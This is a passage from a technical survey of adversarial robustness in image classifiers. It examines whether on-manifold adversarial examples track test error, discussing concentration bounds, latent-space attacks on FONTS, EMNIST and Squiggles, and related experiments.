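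Therefore, no theorem about MNIST can show that a 1% test error guarantees errors within 1.3 of the average digit. The set's direction matters more than its size. A similar set along a direction of low variance had a probability of 0.0001, but its mean distance was 0.084. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a test error of 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but the nearest errors that attacks could find were nearly four times as far away, at 5.0.

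For all these distances, the altered image may leave the data manifold. This strengthens the hand-built example, because an attacker restricted to real digits would have to move the image at least as far. The figure of 1.3 is harder to interpret, because some of the network's nearest errors may not be digits that anyone would write, and those would not contribute to test error.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, extended this approach to photographs. They start from a general form of the sphere theorem. If a classifier's test error is at least a, then the probability that a random input lies within ε of an error is at least

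h(a, ε) = the smallest possible probability of the ε-neighbourhood of E, over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ a.

The ε-neighbourhood of E is E together with every input within ε of it. A distribution is called concentrated if h is close to 1 even for small a and ε, as it is for the 500-dimensional sphere. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched the data for error sets that grow little when widened by ε. They grouped the training images from the densest regions into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. They then measured on test images how much this set grows.

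The table compares the sets they found with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

| Data and budget per pixel value | Constructed set, before and after widening | Trained network, error on clean images and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1.35% and 8.28% | 1.20% and 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 14.22% and 29.21% | 12.70% and 52.96% |

On MNIST the network is nearly as robust as the constructed set. On CIFAR-10 it is far less robust, and the size of its test error can't explain the difference. A better search could widen both gaps, since any set found gives only an upper limit on h. For CIFAR-10, boxes with a probability of about 5% grew to 18.1% when widened by 8/255. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reduced this to 6.3% by using half-spaces instead. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on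 the RobustBench leaderboard has a test error of 6.4%, similar to the probability of these sets before widening, but it errs on about 25% of images under attack.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which robustness on MNIST dropped suddenly as the perturbations grew, and suggests on that basis that MNIST may be highly concentrated after all. That evidence is indirect, whereas a set that barely grows when widened rules out a strong bound at that perturbation budget. A more serious limitation is that the constructed sets may not match the errors of any classifier that a learning algorithm could produce. Real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous images, but the half-spaces are chosen without regard to ambiguity. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore takes into account how much people disagree about the label of each CIFAR-10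 image. Requiring more disagreement within the error set leaves fewer sets to choose from, so it can only raise the estimate of the lowest achievable risk.

### Distributions that come from a generator

If the data come from a generator, one can apply an isoperimetric inequality to the latent codes instead of the images. Suppose that the latent code z has a standard normal distribution, as it does in many generative models, and that the attacker may move it by a straight-line distance of up to η. Among all sets of codes with the same probability, a half-space grows least when one widens it. The on-manifold adversarial risk of any classifier with test error μ(E) therefore satisfies

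R(η) ≥ Φ(η + Φ⁻¹(μ(E))).

| Test error | Lowest possible risk at η = 0.3 | At η = 1 | At η = 2 | At η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 9.2% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 1.8% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.33% | 4.3% | 24% |

This floor falls as test error falls, but the actual risk can be much higher if the errors are scattered. The floor does not depend on the number of latent dimensions, but a shift of a given size matters less when there are more of them. A typical code with k numbers has a length of about √k, so a shift of 2 is almost two-thirds of the length when k is 10, which may change an image a great deal, but only 2% when k is 10,000. Low test error can therefore go together with low on-manifold risk when the manifold has few dimensions. When it has very many, even rare errors are close by relative to the code's length.

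Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the same inequality to prove a result that sounds similar but has a different meaning. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2)

of all images, a latent shift of at most η changes the classifier's answer. At η = 2 this is 83%. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the image itself changes by at most 2L.

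The bound doesn't depend on test error, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier's output changes where the true label changes, and Definition 1 doesn't count such a change as an adversarial example. The theorem therefore limits how far inputs can be from a decision boundary but doesn't imply that any point near them is misclassified.

The accompanying measurements are more direct evidence on whether on-manifold vulnerability falls with test error. Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For each classifier, they recorded the size of the latent shift that is enough to change its answer on a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent code.

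| Data and classifier | Test error | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 11% | 0.61% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% |

More than halving the test error on SVHN barely changed the distance. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with by far the highest test error had the greatest distance. These figures count all changed answers, including correct ones, and rely on learned generators, so they are weak evidence against the quantitative claim. Still, they suggest that the claim will not hold across classifiers trained in different ways.

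Fawzi and colleagues also proved that on-manifold robustness is, in principle, enough for general robustness. They modify any given classifier so that it first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. This doesn't change its answers on the manifold, so its test error stays the same. If an attacker has to move an image by at least r along the manifold to change the answer, an attacker who may leave the manifold has to move it by at least r/2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, but the method requires an accurate generator and a reliable search for the nearest image.

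### Errors in noise

The manifold of photographs is hard to describe, but random noise around a photograph is easy to sample. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a clean image. They assume the noisy copy keeps its label, and ask whether the error rate on noisy copies predicts the distance from the clean image to the nearest error.

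For a linear classifier it does so exactly. The errors lie beyond a flat boundary at some distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), so

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of noisy copies are errors at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A change 24 times smaller than this is enough to cause an error if its direction is chosen to reach the nearest one. In three dimensions, the typical length would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

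Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from it, with errors further away than predicted.

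Individual images can differ more. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

An isoperimetric inequality limits the distance to the nearest error for noisy copies of an image, but not for the clean image itself. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. A classifier could be wrong on every input more than 5.71 away from a certain clean CIFAR-10 image and right on everything nearer. At σ = 0.1 it would err on about 1% of noisy copies, because almost all of them lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the clean image. A typical copy would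 be 0.17 from an error, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one. Experiments have found that the boundaries of real networks are shaped so that errors lie close to clean images as well.

Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise, and training on noisy images made networks moderately harder to attack. Several published defences that only hid the gradient from the attack did not improve performance in noise, so a test with random noise could have exposed them. It is difficult, though, to make errors in noise rare enough to keep the nearest error far away. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. By the linear formula, keeping the nearest error more than 5.0 away requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in noise of σ = 0.6.

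Other kinds of corruption do not follow the pattern. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised accuracy on images with shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8%. But it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 90.4% to 72.7%, and on images with the most severe contrast reduction from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training on noise also lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception even for noise. It resists small changes much better than an ordinary network, but at σ = 0.3 it classifies 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. When random specks replace some of the pixels, it classifies 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a process much like the rounding of pixels described earlier, which makes the network's boundary far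 from flat.

These results extend the claim about generalisation error to other distributions. A photograph with strong noise on every colour value has practically no chance of appearing in CIFAR-10, so a mistake on it adds nothing to the test error, but it does add to the error on a distribution of noisy photographs. Adversarial training can therefore make a network worse on clean images while pushing errors further away, because the two effects concern different distributions.

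Any adversarial example becomes a test error if researchers choose a distribution that contains it, so the extended claim is meaningful only if they choose the distribution before they look at the classifier's mistakes. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but so do fog and low contrast, where the adversarially trained network did worse. The noise results therefore support a connection between small attacks and one kind of test error, but they don't establish that better generalisation overall makes a classifier harder to attack.

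### Separating the attack from limited data

In linear classification, we can calculate exactly how much an attacker adds to the test error without changing the original distribution. Vilucchio and colleagues define three error rates for an attacker with budget ε.

- The robust error is 1 minus the robust accuracy, assuming the best possible attack within the budget.
- The consistent robust error allows the attacker only moves parallel to the true boundary, as in the previous section.
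- The consistent boundary error applies the same restriction but counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

Since the attacker may also leave an input alone, the last two are related by

consistent robust error = test error + consistent boundary error.

The test error here comes from limited data, and the consistent boundary error is what the attacker adds.

The ban on approaching the true boundary has a large effect. In the earlier example, with a test error of 1% and a budget of 0.1, it left only 24.7% of inputs open to attack. Definition 1 requires only that the label stay the same, and under that rule the attacker can reach an error from practically every input. A typical input is about 0.01 from the true boundary, so the attacker can push it almost to the boundary without crossing, then slide it sideways into the wedge between the true and learned boundaries.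 The whole move is rarely longer than 0.03.

Halving the test error makes the wedge thinner but doesn't move it further away, so this attack would still succeed almost every time. The linear model then behaves like the intervals on a line, where narrower error regions are just as easy to reach. Test error and attack success are closely related in this model only if inputs very close to the true boundary are disregarded. Disregarding them may be reasonable, since people might also disagree about such borderline cases.

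Under the stricter rule, more training data lowers all three error rates, but a larger model can raise one of them. Vilucchio and colleagues studied data in which a few hidden factors determine the label, while the classifier sees a larger number of noisy features. Over the range they plotted, adding features lowered the consistent robust error but slightly raised the consistent boundary error. By the formula above, test error must have fallen, so the classifier made fewer mistakes without an attack, but attackers could overturn slightly more of its correct answers.

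Both trends reverse when the number of features grows without limit and the amount of data per hidden factor stays fixed. The classifier's accuracy approaches chance, which raises the consistent robust error and leaves fewer correct predictions for an attacker to change. A two-layer network trained on the same data showed the same qualitative trends. In this model, extra data reduced both test error and on-manifold vulnerability, but extra features did not reduce both, so whether the two fall together can depend on what lowered the test error.

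## The experiment on training-set size, test error and on-manifold attacks

In the linear model of Vilucchio and colleagues, extra training data lowered both test error and on-manifold vulnerability. Stutz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They trained one small network design on between 250 and 40,000 images, which produced classifiers with very different test errors. They then attacked each classifier by moving latent codes. If the attacks succeed less often as test error falls, the networks differ from the classifier on a line whose error intervals kept getting narrower but did not decrease in number.

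### The datasets and their generators

FONTS, the dataset of computer-drawn letters, is the only one of the four datasets with an exact generator. Stutz and colleagues left out typefaces that contained symbols or did not render properly, and produced 112 random variants of each letter in each of the remaining 1,000 typefaces. Six numbers describe a variant: two for position, two for shear, one for size and one for rotation. The generator samples each number uniformly from a fixed range, such as −0.5 to 0.5 for shear and 0.75 to 1.15 times the original for size. The dataset contains 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 960,000 for training and the rest for testing.

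The drawing program is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how the classifier's loss would change if the letter turned by a fraction of a degree. An attack like PGD can therefore adjust the six settings directly. The typeface and the letter are also part of the latent code, but they can't change gradually, so the attack keeps them fixed.

The other three datasets contain real images. EMNIST has 240,000 training images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the classifier labels each face as male or female. For these datasets, a separate VAE-GAN for each class stands in for the unknown generator.

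The VAE-GANs needed some tuning by hand. The setting λ determines how heavily training penalises inaccurate copies relative to the other training objectives. It was 2.5 for most of the EMNIST models but 5.6 for the digit 1. Random samples from the decoders for letters and digits are mostly sharp and realistic, though Stutz and colleagues also show some malformed ones. They trained VAE-GANs on FONTS too, so attacks on that dataset can use either the exact generator or a learned one.

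### The attack in latent space

For an image with label y and latent code z, the attacker looks for a shift ζ that solves

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

This is the same problem as in the regular attack, except that the shift is applied to the code instead of the pixels. Each number in the code may change by at most the budget η = 0.3. Stutz and colleagues search for the shift as follows.

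1. Find the code z of a test image. For FONTS, the dataset stores it. For real images, the encoder for class y computes it.
2. Start from a random shift ζ within the budget.
3. Decode z + ζ into an image, run the classifier on it, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to ζ. The calculation passes back through the classifier and then through the decoder.
4. Change ζ in the direction that raises the loss. Reset any part of the shift that exceeds 0.3 and, with a learned generator, any number in z + ζ that falls outside the range from −2 to 2.
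5. Stop as soon as the classifier changes its answer, or after 40 steps.

Each of the ten numbers in a code must stay between −2 and 2, so the search is confined to the box [−2, 2]¹⁰. This range contains about 95% of the values in a standard normal distribution, which keeps the search in the region where the decoder was trained.

Stutz and colleagues ran the attack on 2,500 test images for each network. The success rate excludes images the classifier already got wrong, so a correlation with test error doesn't simply come from counting the same mistakes twice.

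The budget of 0.3 allows different amounts of change on different datasets, and even for different settings within one dataset. If the FONTS code holds the six settings in their original units, an attacker can rotate a letter by 17 degrees, about a tenth of the full range of rotations. The same budget lets the attacker change the letter's size by three-quarters of the full range of sizes. On digits and clothes, the effect of a shift depends on how the VAE-GAN happened to arrange its codes.

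The search is also fairly short. It uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent whose steps are typically about as large as the learning rate, here 0.005. Forty steps move a number by about 0.2, so a search that starts near one edge of the budget may never reach the other. The measured success rates are thus lower bounds on the share of images an ideal attacker could turn into errors. This matters less for comparing networks, as long as the attack misses a similar share of errors in each.

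### Success rate and test error

Stutz and colleagues used thirteen training-set sizes: 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 5,000, 7,500, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images. For each size they trained five networks from different random starting weights, for a total of 65 networks per dataset for each training method. The networks were simple, with three or four convolutional layers.

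On FONTS and EMNIST, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both clearly fell as the training set grew. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the success rate against test error, networks with lower test error were also harder to fool with on-manifold attacks.

On Fashion-MNIST the relationship was weaker. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the generator, whose attacked images differ too much from the clothing images the classifier actually misclassifies. The narrow spread of test errors probably contributed too, since it would make the same relationship harder to see even with a perfect generator. In the plots, test error lies mostly between 10% and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with a range from a few per cent to 40% or more on FONTS.

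CelebA adds little, because most of the attacked faces look too unrealistic for a mistake on them to count towards test error.

Random variation in the success rates is small on FONTS but not on EMNIST. With 2,500 attacked images, a success rate of 10% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A rate of 1% corresponds to about 25 successfully attacked images and has a standard error of 0.2 points, a fifth of its value. Averaging over five networks reduces this error only partly, because networks trained in the same way tend to fail on the same images.

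### Other attacks and other networks

Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more attacks and three more kinds of network, and the effect went in the same direction each time. The table gives the highest on-manifold success rate labelled on each plot's axis, which shows roughly how high the rates went. The plots also include networks trained by other methods, such as adversarial training. On FONTS, all these checks used the learned generator rather than the exact one.

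| Check | FONTS | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-style attack with an L2 budget | 40% | 3% | 10% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Attack transferred from another network | 6% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| ResNet-13 | 40% | not tested | 20% |
| VGG | 40% | not tested | 20% |

The first check limited the straight-line length of the latent shift to 0.3. This is stricter than the main attack, which can move each of the ten latent numbers by up to 0.3, for a total length of up to 0.95. Under the stricter limit, the attack's success rate rose roughly linearly with test error, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST.

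A simple geometric model predicts such a line. Suppose the codes follow a standard normal distribution and all the errors lie beyond one flat boundary in latent space. An attacker who can move a code by an L2 distance of up to 0.3 then succeeds on 1.1% of correctly classified images at a test error of 1%, on 2.0% at a test error of 2%, and on 3.5% at a test error of 4%. The EMNIST rates are of the same order of magnitude. So on these digits, the errors the attack can find are not scattered so widely that nearly every image has one within reach.

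The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack are less reassuring. It minimises the sum of the shift's length and a measure of how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label. It has no fixed limit on the length of the shift, so it could move the code further whenever this helped to produce an error. Stutz and colleagues ran it for 120 steps, three times as many as the other attacks. Its on-manifold success rate was around 50% or higher on all three datasets, even on EMNIST, where the networks mislabel only a few per cent of fresh digits. Success still rose with test error, but not linearly.

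The two attacks support different conclusions about whether low test error makes on-manifold mistakes rare near typical inputs. For the same networks, these mistakes are rare within a short latent distance of an EMNIST digit but common a little further away. The Carlini–Wagner results may exaggerate the problem, since codes far from the original are more likely to decode into malformed digits, but they still show that the answer depends strongly on the latent distance allowed.

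In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target network. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate network on 10,000 images, attacked it, and fed the resulting images to the target. They counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack. Many attacks failed to transfer, and on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST the success rate sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less. These large drops probably occurred with regular attacks, because on-manifold success rates on those datasets were already low.

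The transferred on-manifold attacks still succeed more often on networks with higher test error. But a success rate of 0.4% on EMNIST is about ten images out of 2,500, and for most of the networks the attacks succeeded on fewer. A trend based on so few images is weak support, and Stutz and colleagues describe these results as much less pronounced.

The evidence from varying the network design is stronger. Stutz and colleagues tested a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers and treats an image as a list of pixel values. It had four hidden layers of 128 units. They also tested ResNet-13 and VGG, smaller versions of networks that were standard for photographs at the time, and cut VGG down to two stages to suit the small images. They ran these two networks only on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST, because EMNIST is much easier. In every case, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often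 when test error was higher. The pattern also held when a single generator covered all the classes, although the attacks then changed the true label of some digits.

### What the correlation establishes

Stutz and colleagues describe the result as more than a correlation. Their abstract states that on-manifold adversarial examples "are generalization errors", and Stutz's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, kept the heading "On-Manifold Robustness is Essentially Generalization" for this part of the work. The experiment tests only the quantitative claim, and the evidence for it is good but narrower than the heading suggests.

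The main difficulty is that test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks may both depend on the amount of training data without depending on each other. Within each network design and training method, Stutz and colleagues changed only the number of training images. More images lower test error, but they may also make the network less sensitive to small rotations or smooth its decision boundary, and either change would itself make attacks harder. The success rate would then fall closely with test error as images were added, but lowering test error in a different way might leave the attacks just as effective.

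Comparing two networks with equal test error but different amounts of training data would separate these explanations. For example, a small network trained on 40,000 letters and a larger one trained on 10,000 might each have a test error of 5%. If attacks succeed equally often on both, test error is the better predictor. If the network with more data is harder to fool, data also helps in some way other than by lowering test error. The study has much of the material for this comparison, since it covers four network designs and several training methods. But Stutz and colleagues plot each design separately and report no correlation coefficient or fitted slope that would show how much of the variation in attack success is explained by test error.

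The small number of latent dimensions also limits what the experiment can show. The letters vary in six continuous settings, and the VAE-GANs use codes of ten numbers. Suppose again that the codes follow a bell curve and that the errors lie beyond one flat boundary, this time facing in a random direction, with a test error of 1%. If the attacker may change each number by 0.3, they can move a code of ten numbers about 0.78 towards the boundary, and about 6% of images are wrong or open to attack. With a code of 100 numbers, the changes add up to 2.4, and the share rises to about 53%. Photographs vary in many more ways than digits do, so we can infer little about them from the low success rates on EMNIST.

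Later work has not settled on a common budget that would make such comparisons easier. When training networks against latent-space attacks, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used a budget of 1 on MNIST and 0.02 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also notes that the attacked images are not close to the originals, because a small change in the latent code can produce a large change in the generated image. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which generator and budget were used.

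Even so, the experiment makes it unlikely that extra data only made the error regions thinner in these datasets, without removing any. If it had, test error would have fallen while attacks kept succeeding, which did not happen with any of the four network designs under attacks with a fixed budget. The same trend appears on letters and handwritten digits, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one dataset.

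### A stricter test

A stricter version of the experiment would hold the training set fixed and change test error by other means, such as varying the network's width or the length of training. It would then vary the amount of training data while keeping the networks matched for test error. A regression of attack success on test error and training-set size could estimate how much each contributes.

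The attack should use the same generator, test images, latent codes, budget and number of steps for every network. Testing each network at several budgets, starting from zero, would be better still, because the growth of the on-manifold risk with the budget would show whether a network's errors lie in a few large regions or many thin ones. A single success rate at η = 0.3 can't distinguish these cases, since two networks might have the same rate at 0.3 and very different rates at 0.1.

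The experiment should also measure test error and attack success on the same distribution. For real images, Stutz and colleagues measured test error on photographs and scans but attack success on pictures generated by a decoder. Using the exact generator for both measurements avoids this mismatch on FONTS, whose program can draw as many new letters as needed to measure very low error rates. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that, for natural images, it is debatable whether an attacked picture still belongs to the data manifold.

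A limited search found no study that repeats the whole curve on larger images, though one may exist. The closest work varies the training method rather than the amount of data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, for instance, compares networks with no adversarial training, with regular adversarial training and with training on latent-space attacks. Such comparisons can show which defence works against which attack, but not how the success of on-manifold attacks changes with more training examples.

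The original experiment would be easy to repeat, because Stutz and colleagues have published their code, the trained VAE-GANs and three of the four datasets, and one script runs the main experiment on FONTS. Extending it to photographs is harder because of the generator. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing photographs from part of ImageNet with the closest images that a StyleGAN, a generator of realistic pictures, could produce. Every image in the new dataset therefore has a known latent code, and the generator's surface is the exact data manifold. Lin and colleagues used the dataset to study defences, but one could also train networks on growing portions of it and attack each of them. This would test the curve on pictures far more varied than letters and digits.

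## A test with an exact generator and true labels

FONTS has an exact generator, but its attack keeps the original letter as the correct label however much the image changes. If an H already lies almost on its side, turning it a few more degrees can make it look like a capital I with serifs, but "I" still counts as a mistake. *When adversarial examples are excusable*, by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and Charles Staats of Google, avoids this problem with Squiggles, a set of images that each show one curve. The classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program can check this for any curve, so Kindermans and Staats recomputed the true label after every latent change.

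### Why separate class manifolds hide the boundary

Kindermans and Staats point out that Stutz and colleagues, like Gilmer and colleagues, put each class on its own, disconnected manifold. This is true of the spheres by construction. For handwriting it is an assumption, because Stutz and colleagues took every image from the decoder for sevens to be a seven, and some handwritten sevens look exactly like ones. A shift in the code could therefore turn a clear seven into something most people would read as a one, and the attack would count as a success if the classifier also labelled it a one.

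Separate manifolds also leave no boundary between sevens and ones in either latent space, so researchers can't measure how far an image is from one, or tell mistakes on borderline digits from mistakes on clear ones. Only mistakes on clear digits are surprising, since any classifier trained on limited data will get some borderline ones wrong.

In Squiggles, a single latent space holds both classes. A small change to the latent code can bend a loop until it crosses another part of the curve, which changes the true label.

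### The generator and the classifier

The main generator, SineNet, draws a curve by adding up 300 waves:

(x(t), y(t)) = sum over i of (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), for t from −2 to 2.

The latent code lists the two amplitudes, the frequency and the phase of every wave, 1,200 numbers in all. The program computes 100 points along the curve, scales and centres them, and shades each pixel of a 60 by 60 image by its distance from the nearest point. All these steps are differentiable, so gradient-based latent attacks work as they do on FONTS. To label the curve, the program joins the 100 points with straight lines and checks whether any two lines cross. About 65% of the curves do not cross themselves, so a classifier that always predicted "no crossing" would be right about 65% of the time.

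Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on about 66 million images and tested it on 98,304 others.

| Training images | Test accuracy | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | 89.35% | 10.65% |
| About 2 million | 97.95% | 2.05% |
| About 66 million | 98.75% | 1.25% |

The task is harder than it looks, since the network still misclassifies 2% of new curves after training on more images than ImageNet contains. The fully trained network also correctly classified 98.72% of the curves from a second generator, Taylor, which builds each curve from 14 polynomial coefficients. Kindermans and Staats report attacks only for networks trained on the full set, so their results, unlike those from the FONTS experiment, do not show how attack success changes with training-set size.

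### Attacks on the code and on the pixels

Kindermans and Staats ran PGD for 100 steps, both on the latent code and directly on the pixels. In latent space they tried nine L2 budgets, doubling each time from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the most damaging was 0.075. In pixel space they focused on a budget of 0.15, where the change is very hard to see.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
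| Ordinary | None | 98.75% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary | Latent code, best budget | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, 0.15 | 12.86% | 87.14% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, 0.15 | 92.84% | 7.16% |

The pixel attack caused almost 17 times as many errors as the latent attack. For this dataset, low test error goes with few mistakes that an attack can reach on the manifold, but it offers almost no protection against attacks that leave the manifold.

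The latent attack still multiplies the error rate by about four. For normally distributed codes, the isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum risk of about 1.5% at this test error and budget, so the network's errors are closer to ordinary curves than they have to be.

The true damage may also be greater than 5.2%. Accuracy began to rise again at the larger budgets, which could not happen with a perfect attacker, since a larger budget also permits every smaller change. PGD pushes the code towards the other class, and with a large budget it often crosses the true boundary and ends at a curve that the network easily classifies correctly under its new label. An ideal attacker would therefore leave accuracy at 94.8% or lower, and taking the worst result for each curve over all nine budgets might give a lower figure.

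Recomputing the labels makes a large difference to what counts as a failure. For at least 6% of the curves, a latent shift of 0.01875 is enough to change the true label. If the original label still counted as correct, even a perfect classifier would have an error rate of at least 6% at that budget, more than the real network has at a budget four times as large. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give a general form of this effect for attacks scored against the original label. They compare the error under attack with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve without one. The excess always lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

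ordinary excess error + probability that a random input lies within the attack's reach of a change in the classifier's answer.

When the true boundary runs through the data, reducing the second term to zero generally raises the first, because an accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere among the inputs.

### Distance to the true boundary

Kindermans and Staats also used the shared latent space to measure difficulty independently of the classifier under study. For each curve, they looked for the smallest latent shift that changes the true label.

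1. Run PGD on the latent code at each of the nine budgets, aiming for the other class.
2. Use the gradient of a network trained on Taylor curves, so that the search is less likely to inherit the errors of the SineNet network.
3. Recompute the true label after each attack, and record the smallest budget at which it changes.

The result is an upper bound on the distance, because the search can miss a shorter route.

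About 6% of all curves lie within 0.01875 of the true boundary by this measure, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassifies without any attack. The network therefore misclassifies roughly 11% of the curves this close to the boundary and 0.6% of the rest. Many of the misclassified curves have a crossing that a person would also find hard to spot. But almost half of the errors without an attack lie further from the boundary, so this kind of difficulty doesn't explain all of them.

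Errors from latent attacks are closer to the boundary than typical curves but further from it than ordinary errors. We would expect this if the attack mostly moves correctly classified curves to existing errors. If an error lies within 0.01875 of the boundary and the attacker can move 0.075, the starting curve must lie within about 0.094 of the boundary. An attack on a curve far from the boundary can succeed only if the network also has errors far from it. Kindermans and Staats call mistakes near the boundary excusable, though they found some remaining errors relatively far from it.

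Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeed on easy and difficult curves alike, and the curves on which they succeed are about as far from the boundary as curves in general.

### Noise and higher resolution

To test whether pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack budget, so the attacked images now lie well inside the region that training covers. The error rate under attack fell from 87% to 7%, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes. They conclude that leaving the manifold accounts for 92% of the successful attacks. The experiment supports that explanation but does not isolate it, because training on noise may also smooth the network's decisions in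 other ways.

They then doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels. Test accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack lowered it only to 98.62%. Compared with the smaller images, test error fell by two-thirds and the error rate under latent attack fell by nearly three-quarters. The two fell together even though this experiment changed the resolution of the images, not their number as in the FONTS experiment. One reason may be that a near miss and a crossing are easier to tell apart in a sharper image.

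In pixel space, the ordinary network became more vulnerable at the higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report the same effect on photographs in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the subject, and found that attacks needed less distortion as resolution increased. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

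Training with noise also helped the 120 by 120 network, which kept 96.50% accuracy at a pixel budget of 0.15. But these images have four times as many pixels, so a budget of 0.30 allows the same change per pixel as 0.15 did on the smaller images. Accuracy at 0.30 was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at 0.15 on the smaller images. Kindermans and Staats doubt that the method will scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows so quickly that covering it may take ever more data. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

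### Known generators with the opposite result

Random testing on the 500-dimensional spheres found no errors, even though on-manifold errors lay close to typical points. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) reports widespread errors on two other kinds of data with a known generator.

The first consists of points in two boxes. Every coordinate lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but until the training set reached a critical size, a search starting from nearly every correctly classified point found an error inside the same box. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised that size almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. The search had no stated limit on distance, so this result is weaker than the one on the spheres, where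 the errors were shown to be close.

For the second kind, Madan and colleagues rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera and lighting at random. They then searched for small camera or lighting changes that made the network misclassify an image. The search drew random changes, kept those that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer, and drew the next round near them. It found a camera change that caused an error for 71% of the images a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and the camera moved by 1.83% of its range on average.

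| Network | Test error | Success with camera changes | Success with lighting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 25% | 71% | 42% |
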